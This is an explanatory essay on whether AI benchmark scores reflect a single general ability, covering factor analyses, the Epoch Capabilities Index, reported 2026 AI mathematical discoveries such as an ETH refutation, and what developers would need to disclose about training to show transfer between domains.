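A format is new to developers only until they learn about it. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in about six months. Release-day scores are therefore the least likely to reflect preparation, though developers could still have prepared for ARC-AGI-3, because Chollet and colleagues outlined plans for it in January, two months before it came out. Release-day scores are also the most likely to suffer from an unsuitable setup. Opus 4.6's score of 0.5 percent may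 have been partly due to a setup that discarded its reasoning.

Testing older models on newer benchmarks would avoid much of this conflict. Researchers could run the 2026 versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-4 when it is released, and again after fixing any faults in the setup. The setup would have to leave out advice about the new tasks, because such advice could prepare the models for them.

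## Do scores that rise together reveal one general ability?

Researchers also look for general ability in existing scores. Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks tend to do well on programming and science benchmarks too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, who tend to do well on many different mental tests if they do well on one. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, contributed to all of these scores.

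*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two claims in Spearman's proposal, one statistical and one causal. The statistical claim is that one dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The causal claim is that a single capacity produces those scores. Psychologists have confirmed the statistical claim many times but still argue about the causal one. In language models, the pattern is often even stronger than in people, and its cause is just as uncertain.

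### Finding one dimension in a table of scores

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The table shows invented percentage scores for four models.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | −2.19 | 0.58 |
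| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 0.73 | −0.58 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 2.19 | 0.58 |

To put the benchmarks on a common scale, the analyst subtracts each one's average, which is 50 here, and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each benchmark then has a variance (squared standard deviation) of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3. The analysis chooses weights whose squares add up to 1 and that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance:

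first component = 0.56 × mathematics + 0.56 × programming + 0.61 × law

This sum has a variance of 2.67, or 89 percent of the total. All the weights are positive, so a model gets a high value by doing well at everything. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first:

second component = 0.71 × mathematics − 0.71 × programming

It accounts for the other 11 percent and separates models B and C, which are better at programming, from A and D, which are better at mathematics.

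The first component's share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how closely they agree. A correlation measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 percent of the variance in standardized scores across five benchmarks, but only 51 percent across 39.

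### What the scores of real models show

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a principal component analysis of scores on 39 benchmarks, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the closest matches in the data, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

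The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. This makes it harder to credit models with a separate mathematical ability. As Kearns explains, if mathematics benchmarks correlated no more strongly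 with each other than with tests of geography or history, their scores might reflect only general benchmark performance.

Each pair of benchmarks in Epoch's analysis shared at least five models, but five is very few. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but the pairs are not independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

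### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The strong agreement led Epoch to summarise each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method it described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

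Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50 percent for a model with an index of 150 and 73 percent for one with 160. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and compares the index to an IQ test.

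The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index assumes a general dimension and cannot show that one exists. The index had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch's comparison, but some of this agreement is automatic because those benchmarks went into the index.

Epoch also calculates versions of its index that each use benchmarks from a single domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares these with the general index. In most generations, Claude models did better in software than their general index implied. They did worse in mathematics, although the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. The domain versions cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall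 pace.

### A stronger factor than in people

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied methods from intelligence research to 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people.

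They suggest several reasons why scores correlate more strongly in models than in people. Fatigue and lapses in concentration weaken the correlations between people's scores but don't affect models. The tests for models were also unusually long, with a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores less. The range of tests was narrow too. None measured spatial ability, and three combined tests of factual knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, so they were practically the same test.

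Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability". They avoid "intelligence" because intelligence tests need novel problems, and a model may have learned the tested material in training. A high score may therefore reflect achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill. They compare this to Watson, which IBM designed to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which beat two of its champions in 2011. Krakauer says they concluded that models show achievement, but they left the question open.

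Krakauer found an even stronger factor in a much smaller sample of 19 models scored on five benchmarks, where the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. He then analysed four benchmarks separately for each period of model development.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
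| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that models became more specialised once some developers built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the 64 percent figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first component would have a large share even if the scores were random. When he instead added models cumulatively in order of release, the share stayed above 90 percent and ended at 93.3 percent. He calls his results provisional because the samples are small.

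Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical effect of removing the component. The benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of around −1/4 whether or not anything has specialised. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

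### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to raise each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything, and developers pay for all the work that requires.

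AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The scores in the invented table above could arise with or without a general ability. In one case, no skill helps with another, and each percentage point on a benchmark costs a developer one million dollars. The developers of models A to D spend 60, 120, 180 and 240 million dollars, divided evenly among the three subjects except that the developers of A and D move 10 million from programming to mathematics and those of B and C move 10 million the other way. In the other case, the models have a single ability worth 20, 40, 60 and 80 points on every benchmark, and differences in training style shift ten points between mathematics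 and programming. Both cases give exactly the scores in the table.

In both cases,

score = weight of the benchmark × F + a part specific to this model and benchmark

where F is the model's ability in one world and its developer's budget in the other. Principal component analysis sees only the scores, so it returns the same components whatever F is.

Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. He argued that if every mental test draws on a sample from many small abilities, the samples will overlap, and the scores will correlate even if there is no general ability. Thorndike's shared elements would have the same effect.

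Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic has concentrated on programming by agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if one ability determined performance on every task. But the data might still help with other tasks.

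The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If scores rise together only because developers pay to improve each skill, models can keep improving at everything for as long as developers can pay, but progress on one skill gives little help with the next.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Release date alone can create a correlation between scores in two domains. Suppose two models from 2023 score 10 and 20 percent in mathematics and 20 and 10 percent in law, and two models from 2026 score 80 and 90 percent in mathematics and 90 and 80 percent in law. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, so the correlation is −1 within each year but 0.96 across all four models. Epoch gives the example of METR Time Horizons, a benchmark that measures how long a task a model can complete and has results for models released from 2019 to 2025. Almost any other test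 would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this effect on 96 versions of leading models, all tested on the same 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Zhu also used factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation that benchmarks share, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of it. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The size of this change is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Krakauer made the same kind of adjustment, and his first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

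A general factor therefore seems to remain among models of similar age. Zhu notes that the adjustment may also remove too much, because part of the trend is real improvement in newer models.

Model size can also make scores rise together. Kearns argues that the general factor found in language models is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. In people, no known design setting determines performance on nearly every test. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If size raises every score, it could do so by increasing one general ability or by giving the model room to store many separate skills.

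Scores could also agree because developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so a subject that the web covers well will be easy for most models. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals, so they are not independent cases. Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by cutting 3,862 models down to 591. Contamination of many benchmarks at once could also make scores agree.

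### Does the choice of benchmarks decide the answer?

Benchmarks that look very different can rank models similarly. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 32 models' scores on tests of physical-world understanding with their scores on nine general benchmarks. The first components of the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.952, and general capability accounted for about half of the agreement among the physical tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in ten common benchmarks, and warns that many of them measure the same thing.

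Scores on safety benchmarks rise together less consistently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids false statements. One factor accounted for only 47 percent of the variance, and the analysis required three. The correlation between strictness in refusing requests and truthfulness was only 0.01. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covered 56 benchmarks and found strong correlations among capability tests but weak or negative ones between capability and safety. So comparing old models with new ones does not always produce a positive correlation. The low correlations with safety are weak evidence against a general reasoning ability, however, because how readily a model refuses a request is partly its developer's choice.

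*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a general factor for creativity that accounts for 81.5 percent of the variance across six areas. The paper argues that this factor is distinct from reasoning because it remained after an adjustment for reasoning. That adjustment used a single test, puzzles about patterns in strings of letters, so the creativity factor may still reflect other parts of general capability.

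The next table compares the results. The percentages come from different methods, so only large differences mean much.

| Source | Tests | Number of models | Share of the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 general benchmarks | 19 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 6 areas of creativity | 83 | 82% |
| Zhu | 12 academic and professional benchmarks | 96 versions | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 general benchmarks | 156 | 75% |
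| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning | 591 | 66% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 8 safety benchmarks | 134 | 47% |

### How many dimensions do models need?

Smaller factors can exist alongside a dominant one, and researchers disagree about how many to count. In Zhu's data, only one factor passed the usual statistical test. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu attributes such differences partly to the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep.

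Prediction can test whether extra factors help without relying on the counting rule. Zhu hid all the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven, using four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or work with software tools. The average of the other scores predicted 77.1 percent of the variance, and a version with three factors predicted 80.8 percent, so the extra factors added a little information. The three-factor version did better with the simple statistical methods that predicted best, but worse with another family of methods.

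*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. Each structure was scored on how well it predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90. A general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark scored 0.95, but so did six unrelated factors with no general one. The general factor was needed mainly to explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate, while the benchmark-specific factors contributed more to predicting answers.

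Some researchers prefer to report a profile of scores rather than a single score. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe models as "jagged" because they match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A profile shows users where a model is weak, which an average can hide. It cannot establish why scores tend to rise together, because a model with one general ability could still perform unevenly if tasks also require particular facts or formats.

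### What could separate the two explanations

Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If scores rise together only because developers work on many skills at once, there would be no reason for scores to rise on a skill they had never worked on. But nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the known examples of unusual tests may be a biased selection.

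Epoch AI has since built tests that partly fit this description. *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 newly generated positions, each with a single best move. When it was released in December 2025, no leading model scored 40 percent, while the two best of five human players scored 75 percent on samples of about 20 puzzles. The positions are new, but chess is a familiar subject. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further. It uses a variant of a well-known game and keeps the game secret so that developers cannot prepare for it.

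A good test of the two explanations would take models of similar age and size and compare their scores on such a benchmark with an index that excludes it. A weak correlation would count against a single ability that governs everything. A strong correlation would support broad ability, but it could also come from practice on other games or from a shared habit such as checking several moves ahead.

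Specialised models are another source of evidence. Each successful one counts against the purest deep world, in which a developer could not make a model excellent at one thing without improving it at the rest. Yet these analyses rarely include them, because specialists such as AlphaGo are not usually tested outside their field. Epoch's component analysis left out models with fewer than eight scores, and the index requires at least four. Selecting models that are tested on many kinds of task makes scores look more closely linked than they would be across all AI systems. To correct for this, analysts would have to include specialists and record their failures as well as their successes.

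Training experiments test the causal claim most directly, because they hold a model's size and pretraining fixed. If one general ability fully explained why scores rise together, training in one domain should improve scores in every domain, whereas if no shared ability were involved, it should improve scores only in the trained domain. The results for small models mostly fell between these two outcomes.

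## What do the discoveries and untrained skills of frontier models show?

The most capable models, often called frontier models, are mostly closed, so outsiders cannot run transfer experiments on them and must judge them by what they can do. In autumn 2026 these models solved problems that no person had solved, so the answers cannot have been in their training data. They have also done things that seem remote from a chatbot's training, such as steering a robot. Whether either achievement is evidence of transfer depends on what else the models were trained on.

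### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the solved problems concerns puzzles made of on/off switches. A rule names up to three switches and a position for each, for example "4 off, 7 on, 9 on", and a setting of the switches obeys it if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The task of finding a setting that obeys every rule is called 3-SAT. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method needs about 2^(δn) steps or more, where δ is some fixed number above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, write that hundreds if not thousands of published results assumed it.

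In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes it. Both algorithms need at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps

where C is a constant. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but very slowly. If C were 1, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million switches and 0.36n for 10^100. According to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's paper states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human intervention.

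*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm, which counts the settings of a puzzle's switches that obey every rule. For each setting, a rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores for each setting and adding up the products over all settings gives the count. If a puzzle had 100 switches and no rule linked the first 50 to the other 50, one could count each half separately and multiply the results, which takes 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. In hard puzzles, though, the rules link all the switches.

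The algorithm gets around this by changing the inputs to the rules to build a family of puzzles, one for each value of a number T. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and at certain other values it splits into small groups. The total follows a smooth curve as T changes, so the algorithm can calculate the total at the values where the puzzle splits and use those results to find the total at T = 0.

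Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. The puzzle doesn't split, because both rules read switch 2. Now let the second rule read a blend in place of switch 2:

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

The total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into switches 1 and 2, which have three good settings, and switch 3, which has one. The total is then 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so following it back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

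In a large puzzle, no value of T cuts every link. The algorithm therefore uses a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its switches are on, and works through every combination of summary values. The curve is more complicated than a line, so the algorithm needs either more values of T or the slope and further rates of change at each value. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation.

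Most of the ingredients existed before.

| Ingredient | What it does | Status before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsification | Turns a puzzle with many rules into a collection of puzzles with few rules per switch | Known from work by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane |
| Copies of switches | Replaces a switch that occurs in many rules with several copies, and adds rules that make them agree | Known |
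| Counting with polynomials | Turns a counting problem into algebra | Known, and goes back to Leslie Valiant |
| Interpolation | Reconstructs a curve from a few of its values and slopes | Standard mathematics |
| Rules that change with T | Splits the puzzle at chosen values of T while keeping all the costs low | The new step |

Dias and Lima consider the main technical part of the proof to be the construction that keeps the three costs far below 2^n at the same time. The general idea is not entirely new, since mathematicians often study a hard problem by gradually changing it into an easier one.

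The refutation has no practical use yet. Dias and Lima calculate that, with C = 3, OpenAI's algorithm would be faster than an exhaustive search only on puzzles with at least about 10^126 switches.

Anthropic's algorithm allows a sharper test of whether a method is new. It reduces the puzzle to a sum over tables of numbers in which every pair of tables shares a string of bits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, asked whether its way of calculating such sums is just two older methods in another form. For three tables, it gives nothing beyond the older methods. For four tables, both older methods need at least N^4 steps, where N is the number of possible strings that two tables can share, whereas Anthropic's approach needs about N^3.93. This small gain shows that the approach can do something the older methods cannot. Majdoddin wrote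 the paper with Claude models, which also developed the proofs.

### Were the problems as hard as they looked?

A problem may stay open because it needs a new idea, or because few people have looked for the answer in the right place. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) that they call elementary. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT extensively but write that the main ideas are their own. Most researchers had assumed for 27 years that the hypothesis was true, but once people knew it was false, a short proof took about a month.

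Something similar may have happened with Paul Erdős's 1946 problem of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its model had disproved the leading conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing mathematical tools, apparently for the first time on this kind of problem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. In another Scientific American article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

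This weakens the inference from "no person had solved it" to "it took exceptional reasoning". But it is also evidence against the models merely repeating what they have read. The training data were full of papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In November an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the tables being multiplied, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. A model that only echoed expert opinion would have tried to prove the wrong answers.

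The historical ciphers solved the same autumn probably needed less invention. AFP reported in October that the engineer Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Codebreakers have long counted how often each sign occurs, guessed common words and checked whether the result reads as a real language. A wrong key usually gives nonsense, so a model can check its own progress, much as a program checks a model's answers in reinforcement learning. That so many ciphers were solved within weeks suggests that they needed patient work more than a new method.

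### What an unsolved problem rules out

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot have been in the training data, but the methods and habits needed to solve it may have been. Developers also train models most on mathematics and programming. The refutation is therefore strong evidence that a model can solve new problems in mathematics, but weak evidence that its ability carries over to other domains.

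Some discoveries in mathematics seem to involve transfer between distant specialities. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes OpenAI's proof about how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of game falls when players must win many copies at once. Yuen had proved a weaker result in 2016. OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and adds techniques that are probably familiar to specialists in other branches of mathematics. This resembles the compositional problems in OMEGA, which require combining two known skills. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. His paper was years old by then, so its presence in the training data would not by itself explain why the later model succeeded, though that model may have had more training on proofs.

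Even the claim that a problem was unsolved needs checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. As Live in the Future (2026) recounts, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions.

Unpublished work is harder to exclude. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, gave an account of how OpenAI's work began, which OpenAI denies, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Willison (2026) asks whether, if someone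 uses ChatGPT to solve part of a famous problem, that work could enter the training data and help a later model finish it. A search of published text would not find this kind of overlap.

Announcements of discoveries also leave out most of the failures. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development, and it presents a selection of ten results. Ten successes in 20 attempts would be much stronger evidence of reasoning ability than ten in 10,000.

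A success can also take an enormous amount of search. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents (copies of a model working on parts of the task) 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of work for one agent. Anthropic gives a fuller account of how Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 other copies of itself for a day and a half. Readers can use these figures to judge how much of the success came from persistence, but not to learn what training made the good ideas likely.

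### Driving a robot

Skills outside mathematics and code would be better evidence of transfer if developers had not trained for them. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models drive a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. The uncertainty would be about ten points either way if the episodes were independent, but episodes of the same task are not. Ten tasks are also a small sample of what a robot might have to do.

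Controlling a robot may be nearer transfer for a language model than its lack of a body suggests. Engineers have published years of code, manuals and worked examples for robot simulators, and web-scale pretraining probably included much of this material. A model that controls the robot by writing programs is using its programming skill in a new setting. If it issues commands such as "step forward" and other software keeps the robot upright, the task is more like planning moves in a game. Only a model that sets the joints itself has to learn something quite unlike its usual work, and even then it might have practised in simulators during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not publish a full list of the environments in which it trains its models.

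Developers usually describe untrained skills too vaguely to establish whether those skills transferred from other domains. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said that it had not trained the model specifically for the professional and academic exams on which it tested it, but that a minority of the exam questions had been in the training data. A developer can therefore truthfully deny preparing a model for a test that still overlaps with its training. Press reports say that OpenAI described the model behind the 2026 Erdős result as general-purpose. This means that the model was not built only for mathematics, but it may have had more training in mathematics than in anything else.

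### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He made the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, while trying to explain why models did well on hard tests yet made mistakes that a competent person would not. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

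Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks based on the tests they want to do well on. If so, high scores would mostly reflect that preparation and would be much weaker evidence of how well models do other work.

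Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever answered only that such students have "it", and did not explain what that ability is. He said that nothing in human life corresponds closely to pretraining. He also said that by age 15 a person has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

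Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 660 million words in 15 years. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens, which is several thousand times as much text. This comparison leaves out everything the person saw, heard and touched, which matters far more than text for a skill like driving.

Sutskever considered whether evolution might explain the gap. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution has given them excellent vision, and he thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way, yet people learn them reliably too, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. But mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as language, planning and a sense of space, so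 part of the advantage could still be inherited. He also compares people who have had years of schooling with models that have had a different kind of preparation.

The discoveries of 2026 do not refute Sutskever's view. He never denied that models could excel where they had trained, and a student who had practised for 10,000 hours might well solve an open problem in the subject. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable, and that the outside experts wrote a clearer one before publication. This fits Sutskever's view, since a person able to find such a proof could usually explain it to a colleague. But the draft may have been unreadable because nobody had asked for a readable one.

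The ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's view, and they are the closest thing to a direct comparison of how much practice people and models need. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the levels in fewer moves than the typical person. But the games measure how fast a model works out rules while it plays, with its parameters fixed, after training of unknown length. Sutskever was mainly talking about the training itself, which still takes far more examples than a person needs. His claim and Astra's result can both be true if enormous amounts of training produce a model that learns quickly afterwards.

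The same family of new models can prove theorems, solve ciphers and steer a robot, which also seems to count against Sutskever's view. But if developers trained the models separately in each skill, this breadth would come from that training rather than from transfer between domains. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new practice environments for reinforcement learning.

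### What developers would have to disclose

Developers could turn these achievements into evidence about transfer by publishing facts about training that matter for each case.

| Achievement | Overlap that could explain it | Disclosure that would test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Training on proofs about 3-SAT and on the methods in the new proof | How much of the training was on proofs, and whether the model could find the key construction before that part of the training |
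| Historical ciphers | Practice on generated ciphers, or published solutions of letters in the same code | Whether the training included codebreaking, and a search of the data for related letters |
| Driving a humanoid robot | Simulator code in pretraining, or robot tasks in reinforcement learning | A list of the simulated environments, and the score of an earlier copy that never trained in them |

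In each case, developers would also have to report every attempt, including the failures, with how much computing it used and what help people gave. For open problems, they would have to say whether the training data included users' conversations about the same problem.

Scores from earlier copies of the model would be the most useful evidence, because they show which stage of training produced the skill. If a copy fails to control the robot after pretraining but succeeds after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, the gain counts as transfer under the definition researchers use for small models. If the copy already succeeds after pretraining, the later training explains little of the skill. The skill might then come from the published simulator code or from something more general, and only a search of the pretraining data could help tell which.

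A developer could also name a skill in advance, leave it out of all training after pretraining, and let an outside group test the finished model. An auditor with confidential access could confirm that the skill was left out, so the developer would not have to publish its data. The skill would have to be one that customers did not need, or the developer would have a commercial reason to train for it.
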